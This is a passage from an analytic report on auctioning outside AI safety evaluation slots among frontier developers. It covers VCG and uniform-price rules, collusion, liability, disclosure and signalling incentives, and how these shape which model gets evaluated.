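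The problem can be severe when there are few bidders. Ausubel and colleagues consider two bidders and two items. Each bidder values the two items equally, at an amount per item drawn at random between 0 and 100. In one equilibrium, each bids its true value for one item and zero for the other. Each wins one item, the price is zero, and the items are worth an average total of 100 to their winners, compared with 133 if the bidder who valued them more always got both. Truthful bidding is also an equilibrium in this case, but not when a second item is worth less to a bidder than the first.

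People do lower their bids for a second unit under a uniform price, at least when enough money is at stake. List and Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions*, ran 164 auctions at a sports card show in Florida, half under the Vickrey rule and half under a uniform price. Each auction had two bidders and two identical cards. For the two kinds of card worth about $70, bids for a second copy averaged $29 and $42 under the Vickrey rule but $17 and $31 under the uniform price. The two bidders won one card each in 65% of the uniform-price auctions and 42% of the Vickrey ones. For $3 cards, the differences in second bids were too small to distinguish from chance.

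Revenue was about the same under both pricing rules, though. Bids for a first copy of the expensive cards were $10 or more higher under the uniform price, and List and Lucking-Reiley knew of no theory that explained this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a uniform price changes who gets what, but weak evidence that it lowers sellers' revenue.

Large companies seem to learn demand reduction quickly. In Germany's ascending auction of mobile licences in August 2000, Deutsche Telekom could probably have ended the bidding by asking for two blocks instead of three. It kept bidding for three for about 40 more rounds, won two anyway, and paid about $2 billion extra. Austria held a similar auction three months later with mostly the same companies. All but one cut their demands at the first opportunity, and prices ended only 15% above the low starting level.

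### Reviews of different kinds

So far the slots have been interchangeable. But cyber, biology and alignment reviews need different staff and address different questions, so a developer may value them differently, and the value of one may depend on whether the developer also gets another. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule covers this case. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves supplied its general principle in the early 1970s.

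Each developer *i* reports a value *vᵢ*(*S*) for every package *S* of reviews it might receive. There are seven possible packages with three reviews and 1,023 with ten.

- **Allocation.** The seller gives each developer *i* a package *Sᵢ*, possibly empty, without giving any review to two developers. It chooses the packages that make the total *v₁*(*S₁*) + … + *vₙ*(*Sₙ*) as large as possible. Call this total *W*.
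- **Payment.** The seller repeats the calculation without developer *i* and gets a total of *W₋ᵢ*. Developer *i* then pays *pᵢ* = *W₋ᵢ* − (*W* − *vᵢ*(*Sᵢ*)).

The bracketed term is the value the other developers get from the chosen allocation, so *i* again pays the loss it imposes on them. For two identical slots, the formula gives the same payments as before, 4 million and 5 million.

Developer *i*'s payoff is the true value of its package, plus the value the others report for theirs, minus *W₋ᵢ*. Its report can't affect *W₋ᵢ*. If *i* reports its true values, the seller chooses the allocation that maximises the sum of the other two terms, so a false report can't leave *i* better off than a truthful one.

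Ausubel and Milgrom described the general rule as largely unused, but online advertising companies have since adopted it. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, report that Facebook used it for its adverts and that Google adopted a version in 2012 for adverts matched to the text of web pages. Google had considered it ten years earlier but set it aside, partly because it was harder to explain to advertisers. Even in 2012 the engineers had to handle many awkward special cases. An auction of evaluation slots would have few bidders and run perhaps a few times a year, whereas an advertising exchange has many bidders and runs constantly.

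### A developer that needs two reviews together

Suppose developer E has promised not to release its model until outsiders have reviewed it for both cyber and biological risks. One review alone is worth nothing to E, but both together are worth 6 million dollars. Developer F wants only the cyber review and developer G wants only the biology review, and each values its review at 7 million dollars. These figures are invented too, but the structure comes from an example by Ausubel and Milgrom.

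F and G win because their reviews are worth 14 million dollars together, while E's pair is worth 6 million. Without F, the best the seller could do is give the biology review to G, for a total value of 7 million. G gets the same 7 million when F takes part, so F doesn't reduce what the others get and pays nothing. The same is true of G, so the seller receives nothing, although E would have paid up to 6 million.

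Without G, F would have had to outbid E and would have paid 6 million. G's entry therefore cuts the seller's income from 6 million to zero. A seller that needed the money would have a reason to look for grounds to reject G's application.

This happened in the US sale of former television frequencies in 2016–17, which *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) describes. One stage fixed how many blocks each company won, and a later VCG stage settled which blocks it got. In an area covering parts of Illinois and Wisconsin, T-Mobile bid $3.5 million and U.S. Cellular $8.7 million for the blocks they received, and neither paid anything for them. Dish had bid about $237,000 for one of the blocks that U.S. Cellular got free. The choice among blocks was a small part of the sale, so the damage was limited.

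*Bidding jointly.* Suppose F and G value their reviews at only 2 million dollars each. E should win both reviews and pay 4 million. But if F and G each bid 7 million, they win and again pay nothing. Each gains 2 million, and the reviews go to developers that value them at 4 million in total, although E values them at 6 million. In a single-item auction, losing bidders can't profit by raising their bids together, because whichever one wins must pay at least the bid of the bidder that would otherwise have won.

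The plan is risky because if F bids 7 million and G bids its true value of 2 million, F must pay 4 million for a review worth 2 million. But G gains nothing by doing this, since it gets its review free either way. So the two developers would need some trust in each other, but neither would gain by cheating.

*Bidding under false names.* A single developer, H, could do the same thing. If each review is worth 2 million to H and the pair is worth 4 million, H loses to E when it bids honestly. But if H enters under two names, and each name bids 7 million for one review, it wins both for free. A different payment rule won't solve this in general, because Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved that no package auction can both rule out profitable false names and always give the items to those who value them most.

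Using false names can also raise a bidder's payment. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example with two identical items, scaled here to millions of dollars. A bidder needs both items and values the pair at 10. If its rival also needs both and values them at 8, the bidder pays 8 under its own name, but only 3 + 3 = 6 if it splits into two names that bid 5 each. If the rival instead wants a single item and values it at 4, the bidder pays 4 under its own name and 4 + 4 = 8 under two. A bidder that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces has to weigh the possible saving against the possible loss. Gafni and colleagues found that with two bidders, honest bidding is an equilibrium whenever each has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting only one item; there is no such general guarantee with three or more.

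All of these examples depend on E needing both reviews. If E valued each one separately at 3 million dollars, F and G, at their original values of 7 million, would pay 3 million each. At values of 2 million, they could no longer gain by overbidding together, because each would pay 3 million. Ausubel and Milgrom proved that none of these problems can arise if the items are *substitutes* for every bidder, meaning roughly that a rise in the price of one item never makes a bidder want another item less. If even one bidder is like E, each of these problems can arise for some values of the other bidders.

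One remedy is to make F and G together pay at least the 6 million that E offered. Day and Milgrom (*Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, 2007) study rules of this kind, which choose prices so that the seller and some group of bidders could never do better by making their own deal. A natural version would split the 6 million equally when F and G both bid 7 million. But F would then want to bid less so that G pays more of the total. Maniyar explains that, under fairly general conditions, a seller that wants such a stable outcome with prices other than the VCG ones has to give up truthful bidding as a dominant strategy.

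### What would matter with only a few developers

If the seller charges a uniform price, demand reduction is probably the most serious of these problems for evaluation slots. When only four or five companies are bidding, a developer that wants several slots has a good chance of setting the price with one of its own bids. *Demand Reduction in Multi-Unit Auctions with Varying Numbers of Bidders* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, List and Reiley, 2006) found in further sports card auctions that the effect became much smaller as the number of bidders grew, but the seller can't increase the number of frontier developers.

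The seller could use the Vickrey payments and put up with complaints about unequal prices. A limit of one slot per developer would be simpler, and would make the uniform price strategy-proof again. The Swiss regulators also capped how much spectrum one company could buy, though their aim was to protect competition. In the original example the limit loses no value, because A wasn't going to win a second slot anyway. If A valued its second slot at 7 million, the limit would lose 1 million of value, which seems acceptable for a rule that everyone can understand. The limit should cover a period such as six months, not just one auction. Otherwise A could hold back in one sale to keep prices low in the next. Ausubel and colleagues expect a similar problem when identical items are sold in sequence.

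Bidding under false names should be easy to stop. Frontier developers are few and well known, and an evaluator would notice that it was testing the same model twice. A rule of one bidder per model would also cover a subsidiary or business partner bidding on a developer's behalf.

Joint bidding by losers is harder to rule out, since a handful of companies could easily talk to each other. But it requires a strong bidder that needs a package and weaker ones that want different parts of it, which is unusual. A reserve price also discourages it. With a reserve of 2 million dollars per review, F and G would pay 2 million each, so their joint bid would gain them nothing if each review is worth 2 million to them. Agreements among developers that expect to win seem a bigger danger, and they can work even with a single slot.

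The same reserve would reduce the revenue shortfall. In the original example, where F and G bid 7 million, the seller would get 4 million instead of nothing. If evaluators receive a flat fee from a fund, the remaining shortfall wouldn't affect their pay. E might still complain that it offered more for the pair than the winners paid.

It is harder to say how common developers like E would be. A company that has promised outside tests in several areas before release may get little from only one of them. The seller could offer such companies a standard bundle of cyber, biology and alignment reviews as a single lot, which would bring back the simple second-price auction. But bundling is wasteful when developers want different things. If the seller sold the cyber and biology reviews only as a pair, only one of F and G could win, so the reviews would create $7 million of value instead of $14 million.

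A package auction also needs one seller with authority over all the reviews. But evaluators specialise in different risks, so E might have to buy its reviews from different organisations in separate auctions. It could then win only one, and pay a high price for a review that does not by itself allow it to release its model. Unless evaluators agreed to sell through a common auctioneer, this risk would probably trouble developers more than any weakness of the VCG rule.

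## What a truthful bid says about a model's risk

A truthful bid shows only how much a developer would pay for an evaluation slot. A high bid is not a reliable sign that a model is risky or that it is safe. The four developers' values of 9, 6, 4 and 1 million dollars depend on what each developer expects the evaluators to find, but the same four models can produce opposite rankings depending on who bears the cost of a fault and who hears about it.

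### From fault probability to value

Each developer has a private estimate, *r*, of the chance that an evaluation would find a serious fault in its model. In the running example, *r* is 0.04 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.36 for D. Three other amounts matter. They are also invented, and for simplicity they are the same for all four developers:

- *s* is what a developer gains from a clean report. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to have an advantage in winning contracts, especially from governments and regulated industries.
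- *b* is what the developer itself gains by learning of a fault early, for example by fixing it before it causes a costly incident. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, outside assessors can supplement a developer's own expertise.
- *c* is what the developer loses if the evaluator publishes the fault.

With probability 1 − *r* the developer gets a clean report, and with probability *r* it gets the early warning and the bad publicity. So its value for the slot is

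value = (1 − *r*)*s* + *r*(*b* − *c*) = *s* + *r*(*b* − *c* − *s*).

Suppose *s* is 10, *b* is 5 and *c* is 20, in millions of dollars. The bracket comes to −25, so a developer's value is 10 − 25*r*. This gives 9 for A, 6 for B, 4 for C and 1 for D. A developer with *r* above 0.4 would have a negative value and would turn down even a free slot. It wouldn't bid, and the seller wouldn't learn why.

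The value rises with *r* only if *b* is greater than *s* + *c*, meaning that early warning of a fault, minus the damage from publicity, is worth more to the developer than a clean report. Otherwise, a developer that grows more worried about its model will lower its bid.

A seller that knew *s*, *b* and *c* could calculate *r* from a truthful bid, but these amounts differ between developers and outsiders don't know them. A bid of 6 million could come from B, whose *r* is 0.16, or from a developer with an *r* of 0.40 that stands to gain 20 million from a clean report instead of 10 million. If D stood to gain 25 million, its value would be 10.6 million and it would outbid A. The order in the running example is therefore one possible outcome, because bids depend on commercial circumstances as well as risk.

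Even *r* does not quite measure danger, because it is the chance that evaluators find a fault, not the chance that the fault exists. A's 0.04 could mean a 4% chance of a fault that evaluators always catch, or a 40% chance of a fault that they catch one time in ten. Low catch rates are a realistic worry. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want as notoriously difficult to build.

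### The harm that bids leave out

The benefit *b* covers only the developer's own savings. A fault could also harm users, hacking victims or the general public. Suppose that whenever the evaluators find a fault, the developer fixes it and averts 400 million dollars of harm to other people. A slot's expected benefit to other people is then 400*r* million dollars.

| Developer | Fault probability (*r*) | Truthful bid ($ million) | Expected public benefit ($ million) |
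|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 9 | 16 |
| B | 0.16 | 6 | 64 |
| C | 0.24 | 4 | 96 |
| D | 0.36 | 1 | 144 |

The auction gives the slot to A, where it does the least good. The public loses 128 million dollars compared with evaluating D. Under the second-price rule, A pays for what B loses by not getting the slot, but not for what the public loses, because nobody bids for the public. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*.

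The result also holds when the harm is much smaller than $400 million. If finding a fault averts *H* million dollars of harm to others, the combined benefit to the developer and the public is 10 + *r*(*H* − 25), so D is the best choice whenever *H* is above 25. That threshold is low for frontier models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises a new law aimed at single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

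There are two ways to defend giving the slot to A. First, A might have far more users than D, so a fault in its model would do more harm. But the harm would have to be nine times as large, at 3.6 billion dollars, for evaluating A to do the public as much good as evaluating D. Second, outsiders might benefit from a clean report as well as from a discovered fault. Brundage and colleagues argue that shared audits save customers from having to check models themselves. A has a 96% chance of a clean report, compared with 64% for D, but a clean report would have to be worth 400 million dollars to outsiders to make the two evaluations equally valuable. Either is possible for a very widely used model, but it would be a strange coincidence if bids tracked such differences accurately.

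### When the riskiest developer bids most

Now suppose that the evaluators keep their findings confidential, so *c* falls to zero, and that strict liability rules make developers pay for much more of the harm their models cause, so *b* rises to 60. Each developer's value is then 10 + 50*r*. The values are 12 for A, 18 for B, 22 for C and 28 for D, so D wins and pays C's bid of 22 million dollars. The slot now goes to the developer where it does the most good, although none of the models has changed.

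The two changes do not contribute equally.

| Setting | *s* | *b* | *c* | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid | D's bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Confidential findings only | 10 | 5 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Strong liability only | 10 | 60 | 20 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 17.2 | 20.8 |
| Both | 10 | 60 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 22 | 28 |

Confidentiality alone does not stop A from being the highest bidder. As long as *b* is smaller than *s*, a publication rule that only reduces *c* cannot make bids rise with risk. However, confidentiality does bring risky developers into the auction. A developer with *r* at 0.5 values a slot at −2.5 million in the original setting and 7.5 million when findings are confidential. This could matter a lot if the seller had spare slots.

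Confidentiality is also harder to achieve than setting *c* to zero suggests. If developers can publish clean reports and withhold bad ones, customers who know that D bought a slot will draw conclusions from D's silence. Silence is safe only if the seller conceals who won, or if silence is so common that customers infer nothing from it. Silence appears to be that common in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. The study found published safety results for 31 models and no safety disclosure of any kind for 813, although the companies may have run tests in private.

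### What laws and insurers could change

If courts held developers liable for a given share of the harm their models cause to others, *b* would rise by that share of $400 million. With public findings, bids start to rise with risk once the share exceeds 6.25%. The *b* of 60 in the table corresponds to a share of 13.75%. At 100%, the four values would be 25, 70, 100 and 145 million dollars, each equal to the developer's original value plus the public benefit of its slot. This would remove the externality, so the auction would pick the best developer without anyone having to measure risk.

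Real liability would fall well short of that, because victims have to trace the harm to a particular model and a company can't pay out more than it has. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards of care for deploying frontier AI as unsettled, so a developer can't easily estimate what a fault would cost it in court. Liability may also raise *c*, because a published fault gives plaintiffs evidence. If both *b* and *c* rose to 60, A would win again.

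Some people have proposed shielding developers from liability if they take certain precautions, such as submitting to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would make almost everyone worse off. If winning the auction brought such a shield, D would bid high because it has the most liability to escape. The slot might then go to the right developer, but D would have less reason to fix whatever the evaluators found.

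Insurance can strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to find faults early. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues, and a developer without cover has a strong incentive. Cheap cover weakens it. If an insurer paid 80% of the 55 million dollars that liability adds to *b*, then *b* would fall from 60 to 16, and bids would rise with risk only if *c* were below 6. An insurer could restore the incentive by charging less to developers that find and fix faults.

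A discount given only for clean reports would raise *s* and make the auction allocate slots less well. A rule that governments may buy only audited models, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for high-stakes uses such as health and defence, would have the same effect if developers needed a clean report to win the contract. Suppose *b* is 60 and *c* is 20, so that D would win without the rule, and the rule raises *s* from 10 to 50. A's value becomes 49.6 million and D's 46.4 million, so A wins instead. The rule would still achieve its main purpose of making every developer want an evaluation, but the first available slot would go to a developer that expects to pass.

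**Mandatory testing.** Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. According to Levi and colleagues, developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 or face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In the running example, a developer with *r* at 0.5 would lose $2.5 million by being evaluated, so it would rather pay the first penalty. The larger penalty would be just enough to make evaluation the less expensive choice. The comparison is loose, because breaking the law openly has costs beyond the fine, and because an Illinois auditor checks legal compliance and the adequacy of internal controls but need not test a model for dangerous faults.

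A stricter law might forbid release without an evaluation. Suppose release is worth 100 million dollars to each developer. If any evaluated model may go on sale, every value rises by 100 million and A still wins. If only models with clean reports may go on sale, the values become 105, 90, 80 and 65 million, and D's disadvantage grows. Under either rule, differences in what release is worth would soon outweigh differences in risk. If release were instead worth 120 million to D and any evaluated model could go on sale, D would win with a bid of 121 million because of its sales prospects.

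Companies' lobbying is loosely consistent with the formula, since developers that expect an evaluation to hurt them have the most to lose from a mandate. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that Illinois kept its audit requirement despite fierce lobbying, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. But Anthropic and OpenAI already worked with outside evaluators, so a mandate would burden them less whatever they thought of their models.

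The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would set a national rule requiring independent audits under uniform standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports it. But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

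The Illinois law requires developers to publish a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it, which would keep *c* well above zero. Voluntary arrangements vary more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. The paper also considers an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before publication. This would make developers more willing to take part, but it would also let them block adverse findings altogether.

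*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a more promising compromise. The developer and an oversight body would both receive the full report. The developer would then have to document its response to each problem, the evaluators would retest, and unresolved problems would stay visible in the record. A developer could then avoid its main loss by fixing the faults. This would bring more risky developers into the auction and give them a reason to act on the findings. It wouldn't by itself put D ahead of A, because *b* would still be less than *s*.

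### Do companies act on outside findings?

The estimate of 16 to 144 million dollars in public benefits rests on the assumption that developers fix every fault that evaluators find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, is the largest check of that assumption so far. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of these findings, 179 concerned an identifiable model or developer and met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Governments had taken up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

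This is good evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted, and weaker evidence that companies don't act. A company that fixed a fault quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. Many of the reports also came from people the developer hadn't invited, and a developer that has paid 6 million dollars for an evaluation may take the results more seriously. Brundage and colleagues point to cases where developers gave the UK and US institutes access for testing before release, the institutes found safety problems, and the developers addressed them before the models went out.

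Companies also seem reluctant to respond publicly after something has gone wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 64 reports that contributors to an incident database had labelled as responses to AI harms. Only five were official statements volunteered by the developer or deployer. Others were comments obtained by journalists or regulators, and these often blamed users or another company. The incidents involved many kinds of businesses using AI, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier developers.

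If developers fixed only 14% of the faults that evaluators found, matching the share of documented responses in the Belfer Center study, the public benefit of a slot would be about $2 million for A and $20 million for D. D would still be the better choice, but by $18 million instead of $128 million. Most of the benefit of allocating slots well could disappear unless the winner has to fix what the evaluators find. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she lists include mandatory repairs, measurement standards and ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks.

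The low rate of visible responses may also indicate that *b* is small today. A company that expected to save 60 million dollars by dealing with each fault would probably do so, and might well want the credit.

### Prices compared with rations

Economists have long known that the highest bidder may not have the greatest need. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, Weitzman (1977) worked out when a market does better than giving everyone an equal share. He had in mind goods that society wants to go to those who need them most, such as medical care and legal aid.

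In his model, a consumer facing price *p* buys *A* − *B*λ*p* + ε units. Here *A* and *B* are constants, ε measures how far the consumer's need is above or below average, and λ is how much an extra dollar matters to that consumer, so it is high for the poor. The ideal is for each consumer to get the average share plus ε. Weitzman scored each system by its mean squared distance from this ideal. Equal rations ignore need, so they score V[ε], the variance of need. The market responds fully to need but also to wealth, and scores *B*²*p*²V[λ]. The market's advantage is therefore

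δ = V[ε] − *B*²*p*²V[λ].

Prices do better than rations when needs vary widely and wealth is fairly equal, and worse in the opposite case. A higher market price also favours rations, because differences in wealth then matter more.

Suppose an evaluator has 40 weeks of staff time to divide among four developers, who need 4, 8, 12 and 16 weeks. Equal rations give each developer 10 weeks. The average squared gap between the weeks needed and received is then 20, and a lower score is better. Now suppose the first and last developers are rich and buy 4 weeks more than they need, while the other two are short of money and buy 4 weeks less. The market gives them 8, 4, 8 and 20 weeks and scores 16, slightly better than rations. If the difference is 6 weeks instead of 4, the market scores 36 and rations do better.

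In Weitzman's model, prices misallocate goods only because some people have more money. Among people with the same income, those with greater needs always buy more. That assumption is reasonable for medical care, where patients feel their own illness. It fails for evaluation slots when the harm falls on others and a bad report hurts the developer. Suppose all four developers are equally rich but those with riskier models buy less, taking 16, 12, 8 and 4 weeks from the least risky model to the riskiest. The market then scores 80, four times as bad as equal rations. Redistributing money between developers wouldn't help, because differences in wealth didn't cause the misallocation.

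With only one slot, the equivalent of an equal ration is a lottery. In the running example, a lottery would produce an average public benefit of $80 million, compared with $16 million from the auction. With confidential findings and strong liability, the auction would produce $144 million.

Weitzman warned that his comparison leaves out what happens to the money a market raises, which he thought might be the most relevant consideration. A's payment of 6 million dollars would more than cover a second evaluation for D at the hypothetical cost of 2 million used earlier. If the seller could hire the staff, the auction would look much better. But experienced staff were scarce in 2026, so most of the money would have to go into training, and D's model might be on sale long before the new evaluators were ready.

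### What developers know and regulators don't

The best argument for an auction is that someone must choose which model to examine, and developers know things about their models that no regulator does. They have seen the training data and the failed experiments, and they know their staff's private doubts. They also do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the documents developers publish about new models) and classed 68% as internal.

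California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is based on the same observation. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), it lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. But a regulator that asks developers how risky their models are, and sends evaluators to whichever gives the most worrying answer, relies on answers that cost developers nothing to falsify. In an auction, a developer has to back its answer with money. If *s*, *b* and *c* are the same for every developer and *b* exceeds *s* + *c*, the slot goes to the developer with the highest *r*, and the seller doesn't need to know any fault probabilities. A regulator that couldn't tell the four developers apart would do no better than choosing at random. In the favourable setting, the auction would raise the expected public benefit from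 80 million dollars under random choice to 144 million.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to use developers' private knowledge. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence whose payoff depends on how its model performs in tests. The regulator sets the payoffs so that a provider expects to earn back more than the fee if its model meets the standard, and at best to break even if it doesn't, so providers with bad models choose to stay out.

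Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme can work only if no mixture of failing models counts as passing. This rules out many ordinary checklists, such as one that requires a model to score above 75 on both a cyber test and a biology test. If one model scores 100 and 60, and another scores 60 and 100, both fail. But a provider that randomly switches between them averages 80 on each test and passes.

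In the running example, a risky developer, with *r* above 0.4, chooses to skip the auction and therefore the test, but it can still release its model unless the law prevents it. Developers' private knowledge of risk benefits the public only if a bad model has consequences for its developer whether or not the developer buys a slot. Liability creates such consequences, and so would a condition on release. Publishing the findings of purchased evaluations has the opposite effect, because only developers that buy a slot risk having bad results published. All of this assumes that developers keep bidding their values. They might not if rivals or regulators treated bids as signals of risk, or if developers wanted to keep rivals from getting a slot.

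### A developer that misjudges its own model

Developers know more than regulators, but they can still be wrong about *r*. Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why developers may underestimate their own risks. Close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts, and companies racing to release a model may press their safety staff to narrow the tests or sign off early. Government testers have also found problems shortly before release, which suggests that developers' own checks miss some.

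Suppose D's true fault probability is 0.36 but D believes it is 0.02. Under the second-price rule, D's best bid is still what it thinks the slot is worth. In the original setting, D bids 9.5 million dollars, beats A and pays 9 million for a slot that is actually worth 1 million to it. D's shareholders lose 8 million on average, but the public gets the best possible result because the evaluators examine the riskiest model.

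In the favourable setting, where the auction is supposed to find the riskiest model, the same mistake leads D to bid only 11 million dollars and come last. C wins and pays B's bid of 18 million, and the expected public benefit falls from 144 million to 96 million. The result depends more on developers having accurate beliefs when the incentives are better.

If every developer believed its fault probability was half the true figure, the bids would be 11, 14, 16 and 19 million dollars, and D would still win. The slot goes to the wrong developer when some developers are much more overconfident than others, which seems likely because companies differ in how hard they look for faults. A developer that tests its model thoroughly will have seen it fail in many ways and may estimate a fairly high *r*, even after fixing what it found. One that has barely tested its model may honestly estimate *r*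 near zero and bid less as a result. Outside evaluators are most useful for finding faults that a developer doesn't suspect, and a developer has no reason to raise its bid for those.

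## When a developer gains by not bidding its value

The proof that truthful bidding is best assumes that a developer cares only about the slot and its price, can afford to pay what the slot is worth to it, has no side deals and faces an honest seller. Any of these conditions can fail, even when every developer knows its own value exactly.

### When outsiders read the bids

Customers, investors and regulators would like to know how safe a developer thinks its model is. In the original version of the running example, safer developers value a slot more, so anyone who saw the bids could treat a high one as a sign of safety. Every developer would then want to be seen bidding high. The second-price rule makes high bids cheap, because the winner does not pay its own bid.

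Economists have studied the same problem in auctions of patents and licences, where competitors can learn about a company's costs from its bid. In *Bidding for the Future*, Goeree (2000) found that bidders who want to appear strong bid above their values, and that the effect is largest in second-price auctions. In first-price and ascending auctions, the winner has to pay more to appear stronger.

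Katzman and Rhodes-Kropf (2008), in *The Consequences of Information Revealed in Auctions*, worked out how far bids move in a second-price auction when the seller announces the winner's bid. Their bidders differ in production costs, but fault probabilities work the same way:

*b*(*r*) = *v*(*r*) − π₁ × (1 − *F*(*r*)) / ((*n* − 1) *f*(*r*))

Here *b*(*r*) is the bid of a developer with fault probability *r*, *v*(*r*) is its value for the slot, and *n* is the number of bidders. *F*(*r*) is the chance that a rival's fault probability is below *r*, and *f*(*r*) is the density at *r*, or roughly how common that fault probability is. π₁ is the change in the winner's profit as outsiders' estimate of *r* rises. A winner that looks riskier earns less, so π₁ is negative and the bid is above the value.

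Suppose fault probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, so values are spread evenly between $0 and $10 million. Suppose the winner gains $150,000 for each percentage point by which customers underestimate its fault probability, and loses as much for each point by which they overestimate it. With four bidders, every developer then bids 1.2 times its value. If findings are confidential and liability is strong, riskier developers value a slot more, so a developer that wants to look safe bids less than its value. The amounts in the table are invented and are in millions of dollars.

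| Developer | Value, original setting | Bid | Value, confidential findings and strong liability | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10.8 | 12 | 11.8 |
| B | 6 | 7.2 | 18 | 17.2 |
| C | 4 | 4.8 | 22 | 20.8 |
| D | 1 | 1.2 | 28 | 26.2 |

In the original setting, A still wins but pays 7.2 million instead of 6 million. Customers know that every bid is a fifth too high, so they can still work out the true fault probability. But bidding its true value of 9 million would cost A 900,000 dollars, because customers would infer a fault probability of 0.10 instead of 0.04.

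The distortion shrinks as the number of bidders grows, because an inflated bid becomes more likely to win at a price above the bidder's value. In the original setting, bids would be 60% above value with two bidders but only 5% above with 13. Frontier developers are few, so the effect could be large. With confidential findings and strong liability, if each percentage point were worth more than 1.5 million dollars, developers would want to look safe so much that riskier ones would no longer bid more than safer ones, and outsiders could not infer fault probabilities from the bids.

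Developers would respond to what outsiders believe about bids, even if outsiders are wrong. If newspapers described the highest bidder as the most worried developer, bids would fall even if safer developers valued slots more.

Keeping the winner's bid secret and revealing only the winner's name and the price helps, but *Auctions with Signaling Concerns* (Bos and Truyts, 2017) shows that it isn't enough if bidders care about their reputation whether they win or lose. Winning still reflects well on a developer, and a losing bid may set the price that outsiders see. In the paper's model, each extra dollar in an observer's estimate of a bidder's value is worth a dollar to that bidder. With four developers and values spread evenly between 0 and 10 million dollars, the bids would be about 13.2, 12.7, 12.3 and 11.8 million, so A would pay 12.7 million for a slot worth 9 million. Valuing reputation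 this highly is an extreme assumption, and bids would be lower under a milder one. With only three bidders and evenly spread values, the model has no equilibrium in which bids reliably rise with value.

An ascending auction protects the winner better, because bidding stops before anyone, including the seller, learns how high the winner would have gone. Katzman and Rhodes-Kropf point out that this makes the seller's promise of secrecy believable, whereas the results of a US government auction may be open to freedom-of-information requests. Sealed bids held by a government testing body could be open to such requests too.

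Keeping the winning bid secret also affects who takes part. If customers will see the winning bid, a developer with a fault probability near 0.4 reveals that it is risky by winning with a tiny bid. If they see only the price, they will take the developer for an average winner, which is better for its reputation. In an auction of evaluation slots, the weakest bidders are the developers with the most to fix. Katzman and Rhodes-Kropf found that when looking risky hurts profits, more of the weakest bidders take part if the seller does not announce the winning bid.

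There is some evidence that people behave this way. Fonseca, Giovannoni and Makris (2020), in *Auctions with external incentives*, ran laboratory first-price auctions with two bidders. Two "firms" then offered each bidder a wage based on what the auction had revealed about the bidder's value. Bidders bid more than they did without the wage stage, and for most disclosure rules they overbid more when the firms were more likely to see their bids. The exception was the rule that disclosed only the losing bid. Of the rules tested, this one is closest to publishing the price of a second-price auction, so the theory's detailed predictions are least trustworthy in the case most relevant to this report.

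### Paying to keep a rival out

An evaluation of B's model may hurt A, for instance if a clean report wins B a government contract that A wanted. Suppose A loses 3 million dollars if B gets the slot and nothing if C or D gets it. Compared with losing to C, winning is worth 9 million to A. Compared with losing to B, it is worth 12 million. A therefore has no single value to bid, and its best bid depends on which rival is strongest:

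- If B bids 10 million and everyone else bids less, A should bid 12 million. It pays 10 million for a slot worth 9 million and loses 1 million, but losing to B would have cost it 3 million.
- If C bids 10 million and everyone else bids less, A should bid 9 million and lose the auction at no cost. A bid of 12 million would again win at 10 million and lose 1 million.

No bid is best in both cases, so A has no dominant strategy. With only two bidders and no reserve price, A would know that B gets the slot if A loses. But *Auctions with Downstream Interaction among Buyers* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2000) shows that a bidder loses this certainty if the seller may keep the item. In the example, blocking B is worth 3 million to A only if B would otherwise meet the reserve.

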